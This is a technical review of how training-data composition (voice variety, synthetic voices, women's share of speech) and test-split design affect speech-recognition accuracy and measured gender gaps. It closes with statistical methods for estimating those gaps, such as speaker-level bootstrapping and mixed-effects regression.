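Speech synthesis lets researchers change the number of voices while keeping the sentences and the number of clips the same. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) used software that imitates a child's voice from a single short recording. They fine-tuned Whisper-small on 16,000 artificial clips in 5 to 80 voices, then tested it on recordings of real children.

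The number of voices made no clear difference on recordings from the collection that supplied the voices and sentences, where the WER was 17.4% with 5 voices and 17.0% with 80. On recordings of other children talking to a science tutor, the WER fell from 22.6% with 5 voices to 20.8% with 40, and was 21.3% with 80. Whisper-small had a WER of 22.2% on these recordings before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on 16,000 clips in only five voices did not help there.

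With 80 voices, going from 25 to 50 clips per voice lowered the WER on the first collection from 18.4% to 17.0%, but 100 or 200 clips per voice brought no further improvement. Having several voices say the same sentence also helped. With 8,000 clips in 80 voices, the WER for the science tutoring recordings was 20.9% when each sentence occurred in one voice and 19.8% when it occurred in eight, even though the second set had far fewer different sentences.

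That result is encouraging for keyword spotting, where the training data consist of many people saying the same few words. The closest direct evidence is an older paper, *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models* (2019), which describes a system that learned to interpret short spoken commands from up to 22 artificial voices. Its accuracy on real speakers rose sharply up to about 15 voices and very little after that. The artificial voices differed in quality, so the exact point where accuracy levelled off may not mean much.

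With a fixed amount of speech, there can also be too many voices. In *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR*, Ogun, Colotte and Vincent (2025) trained a recogniser on 50 hours of real English from Common Voice and 100 hours of artificial speech. Adding 2,457 new artificial voices lowered the WER from 41.0% to 40.2%. Doubling the number of new voices raised it to 40.9%, and further doublings did not help. Each doubling left fewer clips per voice, and the researchers suggest that having enough examples of each voice may matter as much as adding new ones. The real recordings already had 2,457 speakers, so adding more voices probably had limited benefit.

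### Variety in very large collections

Selecting for variety also brings less benefit when a collection is already very large. *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing half of an English speech collection for pre-training. One method grouped clips by the similarity of their voices and sampled evenly from the groups, so that common types of voice would not dominate. With a 2,500-hour collection, the WER after fine-tuning was 19.7% for the varied voices and 19.8% for a random half, which was not a significant difference. With a 25,000-hour collection, it was 18.0% for the varied voices and 18.5% for a random half. Selecting the longest clips worked better in both cases, with WERs of 19.0% for the smaller collection and 17.8% for the larger.

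The choice of voices had a clearer effect when researchers knew whose speech the model would have to recognise. In *Which Data Matter?*, Aldeneh, Seto and colleagues (2026) selected 5% of about 100,000 hours of English speech to train a recogniser with 9 million parameters, small enough to run on many devices. They compared clips by speaker embeddings, which also reflect recording conditions.

| How the researchers selected the clips | WER on Common Voice | WER on clear LibriSpeech recordings |
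|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.1% | 12.5% |
| For variety among voices | 35.8% | 14.0% |
| For similarity to the target recordings | 34.3% | 10.1% |

Variety in the training speech helped on Common Voice, which has many accents and microphones, but made the model worse on LibriSpeech. Similarity to the target recordings helped on both. A small model has limited capacity, so training it on voices and recording conditions unlike those it will encounter can make it less accurate in use. For a device that people with many accents will use, the target recordings would have to include all those accents, or the selected training speech could leave some of them out.

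## The share of women and men in training data

Experiments that vary women's share of the training speech only partly support the idea that a low share explains why a recogniser makes more mistakes for women. In many corpora, well under half of the speech comes from women. If this explained the gap, balancing the corpus would remove it.

### What the simple account predicts

Training lowers the average loss over all clips. If s is women's share of the clips, that average is

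average loss = s × women's loss + (1 − s) × men's loss

Suppose a model has a single adjustable setting. It recognizes women's speech best at one value and men's at another, one unit away, and each group's extra loss is the square of the setting's distance from that group's best value. If women's share of the training data is s, the average loss is lowest when the setting is 1 − s from women's best value and s from men's. The extra loss is then (1 − s)² for women and s² for men.

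| Women's share | Women's extra loss | Men's extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

On this account, raising women's share lowers their error and raises men's. The gap disappears at 50% and favours women at 70%.

A real network has millions of weights and can learn different patterns for different voices, so fitting one group should interfere less with fitting another. The share of women and men would then matter mainly because it determines how much speech from each group the network learns from. Raising women's share of a fixed-size corpus from 30% to 70% provides 2.3 times as much women's speech. If both groups followed the Kinyarwanda learning curve, where doubling the speech removes about 11% of the errors, this change would remove about 13% of women's errors and increase men's by about 15%. *Representation Matters* (2021), a general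 machine-learning paper, uses a scaling model to relate each group's accuracy to its share of the training data, and finds a setting where such a model is too simple.

Both versions assume that women's and men's speech is equally hard to recognise. They also treat people of the same gender as interchangeable.

### French radio and television

An early study, *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019), tested a recogniser trained on about 100 hours of French broadcasts. Women were 33% of the speakers in the training data but supplied 23% of the speech. On 70 hours of test broadcasts, the average word error rate (WER) was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. This overall result fits the simple account that recognisers make more errors on groups that supply less of the training speech.

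However, the gap varied with the type of speech and how much the person spoke. In spontaneous speech, such as debates and entertainment shows, women's average WER was 61.3% and men's was 46.5%. In prepared speech, mostly news reports, women's median WER was 18% and men's was 21%. Among presenters and others who spoke often and at length in a programme, the median was 21% for both women and men. Among people who spoke only briefly, women averaged 49.0% and men 38.6%. This suggests that women's small share of the training speech is not enough by itself to cause a gap, since women did no worse than men in prepared speech or among those who spoke often and at length.

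Garnerin and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because their recogniser adapted to each speaker using that person's own speech. A presenter supplies enough speech for this adaptation to make up for the shortage of women in the training data, while an occasional guest does not. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the share of women in the training data still affects accuracy. But the study used only one training set, so it cannot show whether adding women would have narrowed the gap.

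### Audiobooks with different shares of women

The same researchers later varied the share of women directly in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021). They built training sets of 3,816 LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of the recordings. They kept as many recordings as possible the same across the sets and trained a new network on each. They also made two additional balanced sets with different random selections of recordings, and two smaller sets (2,671 recordings) with readers of only one gender. The test set had 87 recordings by 40 people, none of whom were in the training data.

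| Share read by women | Women's WER | Men's WER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (smaller set) | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 points |
| 50%, first selection | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points |
| 50%, second selection | 10.2% | 8.1% | 2.1 points |
| 50%, third selection | 8.3% | 6.8% | 1.5 points |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |
| 100% (smaller set) | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 points |

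As women's share of the training speech rose, the gap moved in the predicted direction, but it did not disappear at 50% or reverse at 70%. Women's WER was 12% lower at a 70% share than at 30%, close to the 13% reduction expected from the learning curve. Men's WER was the same at both shares, although the amount of men's training speech fell by more than half.

The choice of readers affected overall WER more than their gender mix did. Overall WER ranged from 7.7% to 10.2% across the three balanced sets, compared with 9.0% to 10.2% across the first 30%, 50% and 70% sets. The fall in women's WER between 30% and 70% could therefore be due to which readers happened to be selected. The gap between women's and men's WER varied less, from 1.5 to 2.1 points in the balanced sets. The gaps at 30% and 70% lie just outside that range, one on each side, which is weak evidence that the share had a small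 effect.

The one-gender sets show a much clearer effect. Women's WER was 3.8 points higher after training only on men than after training only on women, and men's was 3.6 points higher after training only on women than after training only on men, so leaving out a gender harmed each about equally. The gap between women and men, averaged over the two one-gender sets, is 1.9 points in men's favour, the same as in the first balanced set. In this test, women therefore seem to have had a disadvantage of about two points that did not come from their share of the training data, with the effect of the share added to it.

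ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, used the same corpus but started from the pre-trained Whisper-small. They fine-tuned it on 11 sets of 2,671 audiobook recordings, replacing men's recordings with women's one for one to raise women's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They tested on LibriSpeech's harder test set, which has 17 women and 16 men.

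| Share read by women | Women's WER | Men's WER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | 2.62 points |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 0.06 points |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | −1.47 points |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | −0.46 points |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | −0.79 points |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | 0.78 points |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | −0.44 points |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | −0.09 points |
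| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | −0.19 points |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | −0.64 points |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | −1.26 points |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | −1.89 points |

Fine-tuning only on men almost eliminated a gap that had disadvantaged women. A straight line fitted to the 11 results for women rises by less than 0.2 points between 0% and 100%. The line for men rises by about one point, in the direction the simple account predicts, but the individual results vary widely around it.

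ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that a share of 60% to 70% gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness. This is doubtful because they report only one model for each share, and the overall WER rose from 7.58% at a share of 70% to 9.91% at 80%. A ten-point change in the share is unlikely to have such a large effect. Repeating each run with different readers would show whether 70% is better.

They also looked for other explanations. The difficulty of the text and its similarity to the test passages hardly differed between the training sets, so neither can explain the changes in WER. The range of pitch did differ, and they suggest that sets with more varied pitch gave better results. Their figures fit this poorly, because training on only men or only women gave a slightly lower overall WER than training on the balanced set.

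### Gaps in both directions in multilingual models

If women's smaller share of training speech were the main cause of gender gaps, large multilingual models should usually be less accurate for women. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Speech Models for Automatic Speech Recognition Exhibit Gender Performance Gaps*, tested this in 19 languages with Whisper large-v3 and SeamlessM4T, a transcription and translation model from Meta. They used Common Voice, Fleurs (read sentences) and VoxPopuli (European Parliament speeches). Both models were more accurate for women on average on Fleurs and VoxPopuli. Results favoured men in Slovak and were close to equal in Italian. On the Arabic recordings in Fleurs, Whisper's WER was above 20% for half of the men's recordings and 40% of the women's.

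*Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models* (van Zee, van Zee and Søgaard, 2024) gives results for more languages. The table shows WERs for the largest Whisper model on two of the same corpora.

| Language | Common Voice, women | Common Voice, men | VoxPopuli, women | VoxPopuli, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.5% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| Slovak | 53.2% | 42.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
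| Finnish | 28.9% | 14.7% | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| French | 17.4% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| English | 12.1% | 11.6% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Italian | 8.8% | 9.2% | 17.1% | 24.4% |

The same German model, with the same share of women in its training data, has a WER 36% higher for women than for men on Common Voice but 34% lower on VoxPopuli. This reversal must come from the test recordings and the people in them, or from how well they match the training speech.

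*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's MMS, compares models trained on religious readings with models trained on Fleurs, testing both on Fleurs. In 14 of 16 languages, the gender with the lower character error rate was the same whichever data the models were trained on. In Kyrgyz, the rates were 12.1% for women and 7.9% for men after training on the religious readings, and 5.7% and 2.1% after training on Fleurs.

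This consistency again suggests that the gap depends heavily on who is in the test, although any shared pre-training could also contribute. Fleurs has very few speakers. Attanasio and colleagues used software to group its recordings by voice and found only four men and six women in French, and nine men and 38 women in Arabic. In French, one man who is hard to understand could determine whether the models appear to recognize men or women better.

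Van Zee and colleagues ran 651 tests of Whisper and MMS models across languages and groups. They found a significant gender gap in 29% of the tests, with men doing worse in 17% and women in 11%. On Common Voice, which lists speakers' ages, gaps were especially common among young speakers, with young men doing worse. A model that is equally accurate for adult women and men may therefore still have a gender gap among teenagers.

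They also used VoxPopuli, whose speeches are dated, to check whether gaps had changed over time. The gap was smallest in 2010, 2013 and 2015, and varied too much from year to year to suggest a clear trend. Formal speeches may also change less than everyday conversation.

The conclusion that larger models are less fair depends on measuring the gap as a ratio. For German on Common Voice, the ratio of women's word error rate to men's rose from 1.19 with the smallest Whisper model to 1.36 with the largest, but the absolute difference fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.8.

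### Why balanced data can leave a gap

Gaps also remained in the keyword sets that had equal numbers of clips from women and men. One possible reason is pitch. A vowel's identity depends on which frequencies the mouth and throat amplify, but a voiced sound has most of its energy at multiples of its pitch. A voice at 100 Hz has 40 such multiples up to 4,000 Hz, while a voice at 200 Hz has 20, so the higher voice gives less detail about the same vowel.

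Attanasio and colleagues tested whether pitch, loudness and speaking rate could explain errors in their 19 languages. Pitch differed between women and men in every language, but the direction of the accuracy gap varied. Together, the three features explained an average of only 3% of the variation in error between recordings, and never more than 20%. The researchers also compared the size of the gender difference in each feature with the size of the accuracy gap across languages. Only 4 of 18 correlations were significant, and the correlation for speaking rate was positive on Fleurs and negative on Common Voice. Loudness is only a rough guide to recording quality, so noise and poor microphones could still matter.

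Women and men may also say different things. In several of the datasets, the mix of word types and names differed significantly between women and men, even where people were reading aloud. A group that happens to get more sentences with foreign place names will have more errors. But these features explained only about 9% of the variation in error on average, and at most 35%.

The researchers had more success when they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a speaker's gender from the output of Whisper's encoder. Across the 19 languages on Common Voice, the correlation between the probes' accuracy and women's error relative to men's was −0.65. Whisper tended to transcribe women's speech more accurately, relative to men's, in languages where it represented the two more distinctly.

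This could mean that the model handles women's voices better when it has learned what is distinctive about them. It could also mean that clear recordings of women make both tasks easier. The researchers suggest narrowing gaps by reducing the gender information in the model. If the relationship were causal, however, that would tend to make results worse for women, so it would narrow the gap only in languages where the gap favours them. The researchers could not compare the gaps with women's share of the training speech, because neither OpenAI nor Meta had published it.

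Women and men in a corpus may also differ in accent, age or experience of speaking in public. Suppose a model has a WER of 20% for people with a regional accent and 10% for everyone else, regardless of gender. If 40% of women's clips and 20% of men's come from people with the accent, the WER will be 14% for women and 12% for men. This gap comes from accent, so adding more women with the same mix of accents would not address its cause.

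Corpus-wide results can also hide gender gaps that favor women in some groups and men in others. Van Zee and colleagues found no overall gender gap for Whisper in Spanish, but found gaps within most dialects. Results were worse for Mexican women under 40, for example, and for men under 40 with Andean accents. Having equal numbers of clips from women and men would not reveal either gap.

### Pre-training on one gender

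An imbalance in pre-training data could affect a model even after developers fine-tune it on balanced data. Maison and Estève gave this as the reason women had a higher WER in French even after fine-tuning only on women's speech. *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (Boito, Besacier and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of pre-training directly. It compares a French Wav2Vec2 model pre-trained on 1,041 hours of women's speech, another pre-trained on 1,006 hours of men's speech, and an existing model pre-trained on 1,096 hours from both.

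Each model was used in two ways, both with the same 68 hours of transcribed TED talks, half by women and half by men. In full fine-tuning, all the pre-trained weights could change. In the other method, the weights stayed fixed and the model supplied features to a separate recogniser.

| Pre-training speech | Women, full fine-tuning | Men, full fine-tuning | Women, fixed weights | Men, fixed weights |
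|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 17.7% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 25.7% |
| Men only | 18.5% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 25.4% |
| Both | 13.0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 25.9% |

Women had a lower WER than men in every case, even when the model was pre-trained only on men. With fixed weights, each gender's WER was lowest when the model was pre-trained on that gender alone, but the differences were about a point or less. With full fine-tuning, pre-training on one gender raised WER by about five points for both genders, including the one in the pre-training data. Including both genders in pre-training seems to have improved accuracy far more than it affected the gap.

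The one-gender models also had fewer training steps than the mixed one, which could explain some of their higher error. The researchers trained each version once. The test set had only four women and six men, and these four women may simply have been easier to transcribe.

The study still casts doubt on Maison and Estève's explanation. It includes a model pre-trained on 7,739 hours of French, apparently the same one that Maison and Estève used. Men supplied almost two thirds of the hours for which the speaker's gender is known. After balanced fine-tuning on TED talks, this model had a WER of 13.2% for women and 15.9% for men, while on Common Voice the WER was higher for women. Mostly male pre-training therefore does not always lead to higher error for women.

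For some other groups, the evidence that gaps begin in pre-training is stronger. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, trained simple recognisers on the output of each layer of several pre-trained models. Children and non-native English speakers had higher error from the first layers onwards. Fine-tuning on Common Voice English lowered error but barely changed the gaps, and a training method designed to make models fairer did not help either. The gender gap in transcription, by contrast, hardly changed from layer to layer. A model pre-trained only on French had the same pattern of errors for non-native English speakers as the English models, so the mix of speakers in pre-training may not cause the gap even for that group.

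### Speaker verification

The gender balance of training data seems to matter more for speaker verification than for transcription. Fenu, Medda and Marras (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Speaker Recognition*, found that two kinds of network performed more equally across groups after training on demographically balanced data, and remained accurate. *Improving fairness in speaker verification via Group-adapted Fusion Network* (2022) also reports direct evidence, using gender as its example, that imbalanced training data can make verification systems unfair. Lin, Šterns and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice*, report that models trained on VoxCeleb, a widely used collection of celebrity interviews, are consistently less accurate for women.

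The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A transcription system has to recognise the same word in any voice, so much of what it learns from men also applies to women. A verification system has to tell one woman from another, and training on men's speech helps less with that. Herron and colleagues found the same contrast within individual models. Women had higher error than men in speaker identification at most layers, while the gender gap in transcription varied little between layers. A balance of women and men that works for one task may therefore not work for the other.

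### What two labels leave out

Most of these experiments use only two gender labels. Common Voice also lets volunteers choose other options, which Attanasio and colleagues combined into one group for the five languages with enough recordings. In German, this group's error was 37% higher than men's with Whisper and 17% higher with SeamlessM4T. In Catalan, it was 5% higher with Whisper and 53% higher with SeamlessM4T. In Spanish, it was 2% lower with Whisper and 11% higher with SeamlessM4T. The group had only 16 to 86 recordings per language, and the Catalan ones came from eight people, so the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

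The combined group may include non-binary people with very different voices, as well as some transgender people. Other transgender people may have chosen "female" or "male", and the labels don't show how high their voices are or whether their voices have changed. A person's pitch depends on habit and culture as well as anatomy. Measuring pitch directly would tell a developer more than either label about whether a model fails on high or low voices. Developers still need the gender labels to find out whether women, men and people of other genders get equally good service.

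## Data splits and the uncertainty of group results

The measured gap between women and men depends on which recordings are in the test set. If the test speakers also appear in the training set, measured accuracy will usually be higher than it would be for new users. If only a few people represent a group, the gap may reflect those individuals rather than the group.

### Official splits and keyword-speaker pairs

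Common Voice's official splits keep each speaker ID in only one part, so the test set measures accuracy on new voices, except where one person has several IDs. Mazumder and colleagues expected most developers to use only a few keywords from their keyword corpus, which is cut from Common Voice, so they split each keyword's clips separately, aiming for 80% in training, 10% in validation and 10% in test. No known speaker appears in more than one part for the same keyword, but someone can be in the training set for "people" and the test set for "school".

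For a device that listens for a single word, this rule still tests the word on new voices. For a model that distinguishes 35 words, it doesn't. Hutiri and colleagues listed every unique pair of keyword and speaker in their four Common Voice datasets, sampled 80% of the pairs for training and 10% for validation, and tested on the rest. Suppose someone recorded k of the 35 keywords, and one of those pairs is in the test set. The chance that at least one of the person's other pairs is in training is about

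1 − 0.2^(k−1)

The chance that a volunteer in the test set is also in the training set is 80% for someone with two keywords, 96% for three and over 99% for four, so most of the more active volunteers in the test set were probably in the training set too. Two words cut from the same sentence, which share a microphone and background noise, could also end up in different sets.

The study's fifth dataset, Google Speech Commands, came with its own splits. According to *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), each speaker appears in only one of them. Models trained on this dataset were therefore tested on new speakers, whereas many of the test speakers in the other four datasets also appeared in the training data, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

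### How much speaker overlap inflates accuracy

In *Speech Command Recognition Using LogNNet Reservoir Computing for Embedded Systems*, Izotov and Velichko (2025) trained a very small keyword-spotting network to recognise "go", "stop", "left" and "right" from Google Speech Commands, once with a random split of the clips and once with a speaker-disjoint split. They tested four ways of summarising the audio, and with each one the random split gave accuracy 1.5 to 3 percentage points higher.

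For full transcription, *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of splitting the data for 13 languages in an African-language corpus. The original splits were random. The team divided the data again so that no speaker was in both training and test, and fine-tuned three models on each version. The table gives error rates from both studies, with word error rate (WER) for transcription.

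| Task | Speakers overlap | No overlap | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four keywords, most accurate method | 5.4% | 8.0% | 49% |
| Four keywords, least accurate method | 14.5% | 17.5% | 21% |
| Transcription, Gemma 3n | 41.5% | 44.7% | 8% |
| Transcription, Whisper large-v3 | 46.1% | 48.1% | 4% |
| Transcription, MMS | 39.9% | 42.0% | 5% |

The absolute differences are similar, but overlap lowered the best keyword spotter's measured error rate by about a third. The new splits also changed which clips were in the test sets, so some of each difference may have come from easier or harder recordings. Splitting by keyword-speaker pair in the four-language study probably inflated accuracy less than a fully random split would have, because a model never trained on a test speaker saying the word being tested.

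The effect of speaker overlap can be far larger when all of a person's recordings have the same label. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect depression from interviews, keeping the test set and the amount of training data fixed. One model's accuracy was 97.65% when the test speakers also appeared in training and 58.74% when they didn't. A model can learn that a particular voice belongs to a depressed person and repeat that label. In keyword spotting, everyone says many words, so recognizing a voice is much less useful for predicting the word.

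Speaker overlap can also distort a gap between groups. In a random split, a person with many clips is almost certain to appear in both the training and test sets, while a person with one clip can appear in only one of them. Suppose a model would recognise 84% of keywords from new female speakers and 86% from new male speakers. If the women in the corpus recorded more clips each, overlap might add three points to their score and one point to the men's. Both groups would then score 87%, which would hide the two-point gap.

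Repeated sentences can cause an even larger error in transcription tests. Agarwal and Zesch (2021), in *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, used an early German version of Common Voice with 321 hours of speech but only 24 hours of distinct sentences. DeepSpeech, an older recogniser, had a WER of 26.8% with a random split and 43.9% when each sentence was kept in only one part of the split. Repetition is not a problem for keyword spotting, where the model is supposed to hear the same words in use that it was trained on.

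Removing duplicates does not remove speaker overlap. The Ewe benchmark *Nufo* (2026) combines recordings from several sources, including Common Voice. It has no repeated transcripts or identical audio across its splits, but the same person may be in more than one split.

### Corpora with few speakers

When a dataset has very few speakers, holding one out for testing can give unreliable results. Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, compared ten ways of splitting data in five languages with very little training speech. WER varied greatly depending on which speaker they held out, but the average over all held-out speakers was similar to the WER from random splits. They conclude that random splits can be more reliable when data are scarce.

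That similarity may not hold in other corpora. Agarwal and Zesch also tested a German audiobook corpus with about five voices. WER was 17.8% when the same voices could appear in both the training and test data, and 72.1% when they trained on three voices and tested on another. A safer option is to hold out each speaker in turn and report the average and range. For a corpus with eight speakers, this means training eight models.

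In larger corpora, developers can hold out groups of speakers instead. But a few speakers with many recordings still cause problems, as *The Influence of Dataset Partitioning on Dysfluency Detection Systems* (2022) found for software that detects stuttering. The model may fit their voices too closely if they are in the training set, and they dominate the score if they are in the test set.

### Balance within each split

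Hutiri and colleagues balanced the number of clips from women and men for each keyword before splitting the data. The Kinyarwanda dataset has 26,804 clips each from women and men, but its splits are not balanced by gender.

| Dataset | Validation clips, women and men | Women's share of validation | Test clips, women and men | Women's test clips per keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10,496 and 10,238 | 51% | 10,816 and 10,465 | 309 |
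| German | 4,613 and 3,976 | 54% | 3,445 and 4,481 | 98 |
| French | 2,790 and 3,601 | 44% | 3,905 and 3,945 | 112 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,580 and 1,801 | 67% | 2,511 and 3,217 | 72 |

Women supplied two thirds of the Kinyarwanda validation clips but 44% of the test clips. If every keyword-speaker pair had a single clip, a random tenth of the women's clips would be about 2,680, and the number in validation would nearly always be within 100 of that. The actual number was 3,580, so some pairs probably contained very many clips. This fits the small number of Kinyarwanda speakers, who would each have said common words many times.

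Results for single keywords are especially uncertain. If a model recognises 85% of women's clips of a word, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 72 clips and 4 points with 309, even if every clip comes from a different woman.

### Validation sets and the choice of model

An uneven validation set can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose one model recognises 70% of women's clips and 60% of men's, and another recognises 66% of both. Women are overrepresented in the Kinyarwanda validation set, so the first model would score 66.7% overall and the developer would choose it despite its ten-point gap. With equal shares of women's and men's clips, it would score 65% and the developer would choose the second model.

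Averaging the women's and men's scores with equal weight avoids this problem, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the smaller group's score. The men's score would still depend on only 1,801 clips.

Choosing between models on the test set causes a different error. Hutiri and colleagues tried selecting the model with the lowest reliability bias among those whose Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was within 1.5% of the best. They appear to have used test scores. For larger networks at 16 kHz on Google Speech Commands, this lowered reliability bias from 0.012 to 0.00077. But that test set has only about 1,500 clips from women. Treating MCC like ordinary accuracy gives a margin of error of about 0.023 for reliability bias, even if all the clips are independent. Among hundreds of models, some will have almost no measured gap by luck, and their gaps would probably be larger on new speakers.

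A separate test set from the same corpus only partly solves the problem. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of Turkish and Kazakh recognisers, points out that using validation clips to decide when to stop training favours the chosen model on test clips from the same corpus. Recordings from another source better show how the model will perform elsewhere.

### Correlated clips and the effective sample size

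The usual margin of error assumes that clips are independent, but clips from the same person are not, because a model that gets one of them wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this dependence as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to be right for every speaker, and 1 if it gets either all or none of each speaker's clips right.

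If every speaker has m clips, the sample is worth

effective number of clips = number of clips / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance for unequal numbers of speakers and clips, which is B / (number of speakers) + W / (number of clips), where r = B / (B + W).

Suppose a test has 2,500 clips from 50 women, or 50 clips each, and r is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the clips count as about 424 independent ones. If the model recognises 85% of them, the 95% margin of error is

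1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 424) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

Treating all 2,500 clips as independent would give a margin of only 1.4 points. If the men's test set has the same size and structure, the margin for the gap between women and men is 3.4 × √2, or about 4.8 points. A measured gap of three points would then be compatible with no gap or with a gap of more than seven points.

The table shows how the margin changes with the number of clips and speakers, again with an accuracy of 85% and r = 0.1.

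| Clips | Speakers | Effective number of clips | Margin for one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 424 | 3.4 points |
| 5,000 | 50 | 459 | 3.3 points |
| 5,000 | 100 | 847 | 2.4 points |
| 2,500 | 500 | 1,786 | 1.7 points |

Doubling the number of clips from the same 50 people hardly helps, because the effective number of clips cannot exceed 50 / 0.1 = 500, however many they record.

When speakers contribute unequally, m should be the number of clips divided by the effective number of speakers. If a few of the 50 women recorded so much that the effective number of speakers fell to 10, the 2,500 clips would count as about 97 independent clips, and the margin of error would be about 7 points.

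The value of r depends on the model, the task and the corpus, so a developer has to estimate it from the results. The value may be low when an accurate model is tested on similar speakers, and much higher when the test includes a few people with unfamiliar accents.

### Resampling by speaker

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty without a formula for the margin of error. The ordinary version draws clips at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. It then recalculates the result and repeats the process, often thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these results is the 95% confidence interval.

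Drawing individual clips ignores the correlation between clips from the same person. The solution is to draw speakers instead:

1. Draw as many women as the test set has, with replacement, and include all the clips of each woman drawn. Someone drawn twice counts twice.
2. Do the same for men.
3. Calculate each group's accuracy and the gap between them.
4. Repeat the process several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

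Resampling speakers also works for WER, reliability bias and other measures that have no simple formula for their uncertainty. With very few speakers, though, the interval is often too narrow, because resampling the same five people, for example, adds no information about how other speakers would differ from them.

Resampling by speaker makes more difference when each person has more clips. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) resampled by speaker on 8,998 Common Voice clips from 6,048 speakers. The widths of two intervals changed by only 3% and 4%, because most people had one or two clips. In the example with 50 clips per person, the interval would become about 2.4 times as wide.

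### Mixed-effects regression

A regression can estimate the gap while taking account of speakers, words and recording conditions together. For keyword spotting, a simple version is

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × woman + speaker effect + keyword effect

Here "woman" is 1 for clips from women and 0 for clips from men, and b measures the gap. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Each speaker has an individual effect, drawn from a bell curve whose width the software estimates from the data, and so does each keyword. The method is called mixed-effects regression because it combines these random effects with fixed ones such as b.

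If b is −0.3 and the model recognises 85% of clips from a typical man saying a typical word, his odds of being recognised are 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67. The odds for a typical woman are 5.67 × e^(−0.3) = 4.20, or a recognition rate of about 81%.

The regression can also include age, accent or background noise, which helps when women and men in the test set differ in those respects or when one group has more clips of difficult words. Without the speaker effects, the regression would count 50 clips from one woman as if they came from 50 women. For transcription, the outcome can be the number of word errors in each clip, adjusted for the clip's length.

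No regression can separate the effects of gender and accent if all the women in a test come from one region and all the men from another. The estimated spread of speaker effects is also unreliable when a group has only a few speakers. Resampling by speaker needs fewer assumptions, so it is a good default for reporting the gap, while regression is more useful for investigating the gap's causes.

### Averages by speaker and matched groups

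*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* recommends calculating an error rate for each speaker and then averaging over the speakers in each group, so that every speaker has equal weight. If one man has 900 clips with a WER of 10%, and nine other men have 100 clips each with a WER of 20%, the average over clips is 15%, assuming clips of equal length. The average over speakers is 19%, which is a better estimate of how well the system will work for another man.

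The paper also gives a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in WER that the test should detect, σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the desired confidence and the chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 10 points when the standard deviation is 15 requires about 35 speakers per group, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection. The paper describes the test as one-sided, but this figure matches a two-sided test, and a one-sided test would need about 28 speakers per group.

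Detecting smaller gaps requires many more speakers. With the same standard deviation, a 5-point difference requires about 141 speakers per group, and a 2-point difference about 880. Many corpora have too few speakers for this, especially after they are divided by both gender and accent.

The paper's case study tested three recognisers on Fair-Speech, a corpus with 593 speakers. Men initially had about twice the WER of women, but they were also much more likely to be Black, and Black speakers had a higher WER than others. When the researchers compared groups of men and women with the same age range, ethnicity, first language and economic background, the overall gender gap was no longer significant, though Black speakers' disadvantage remained.

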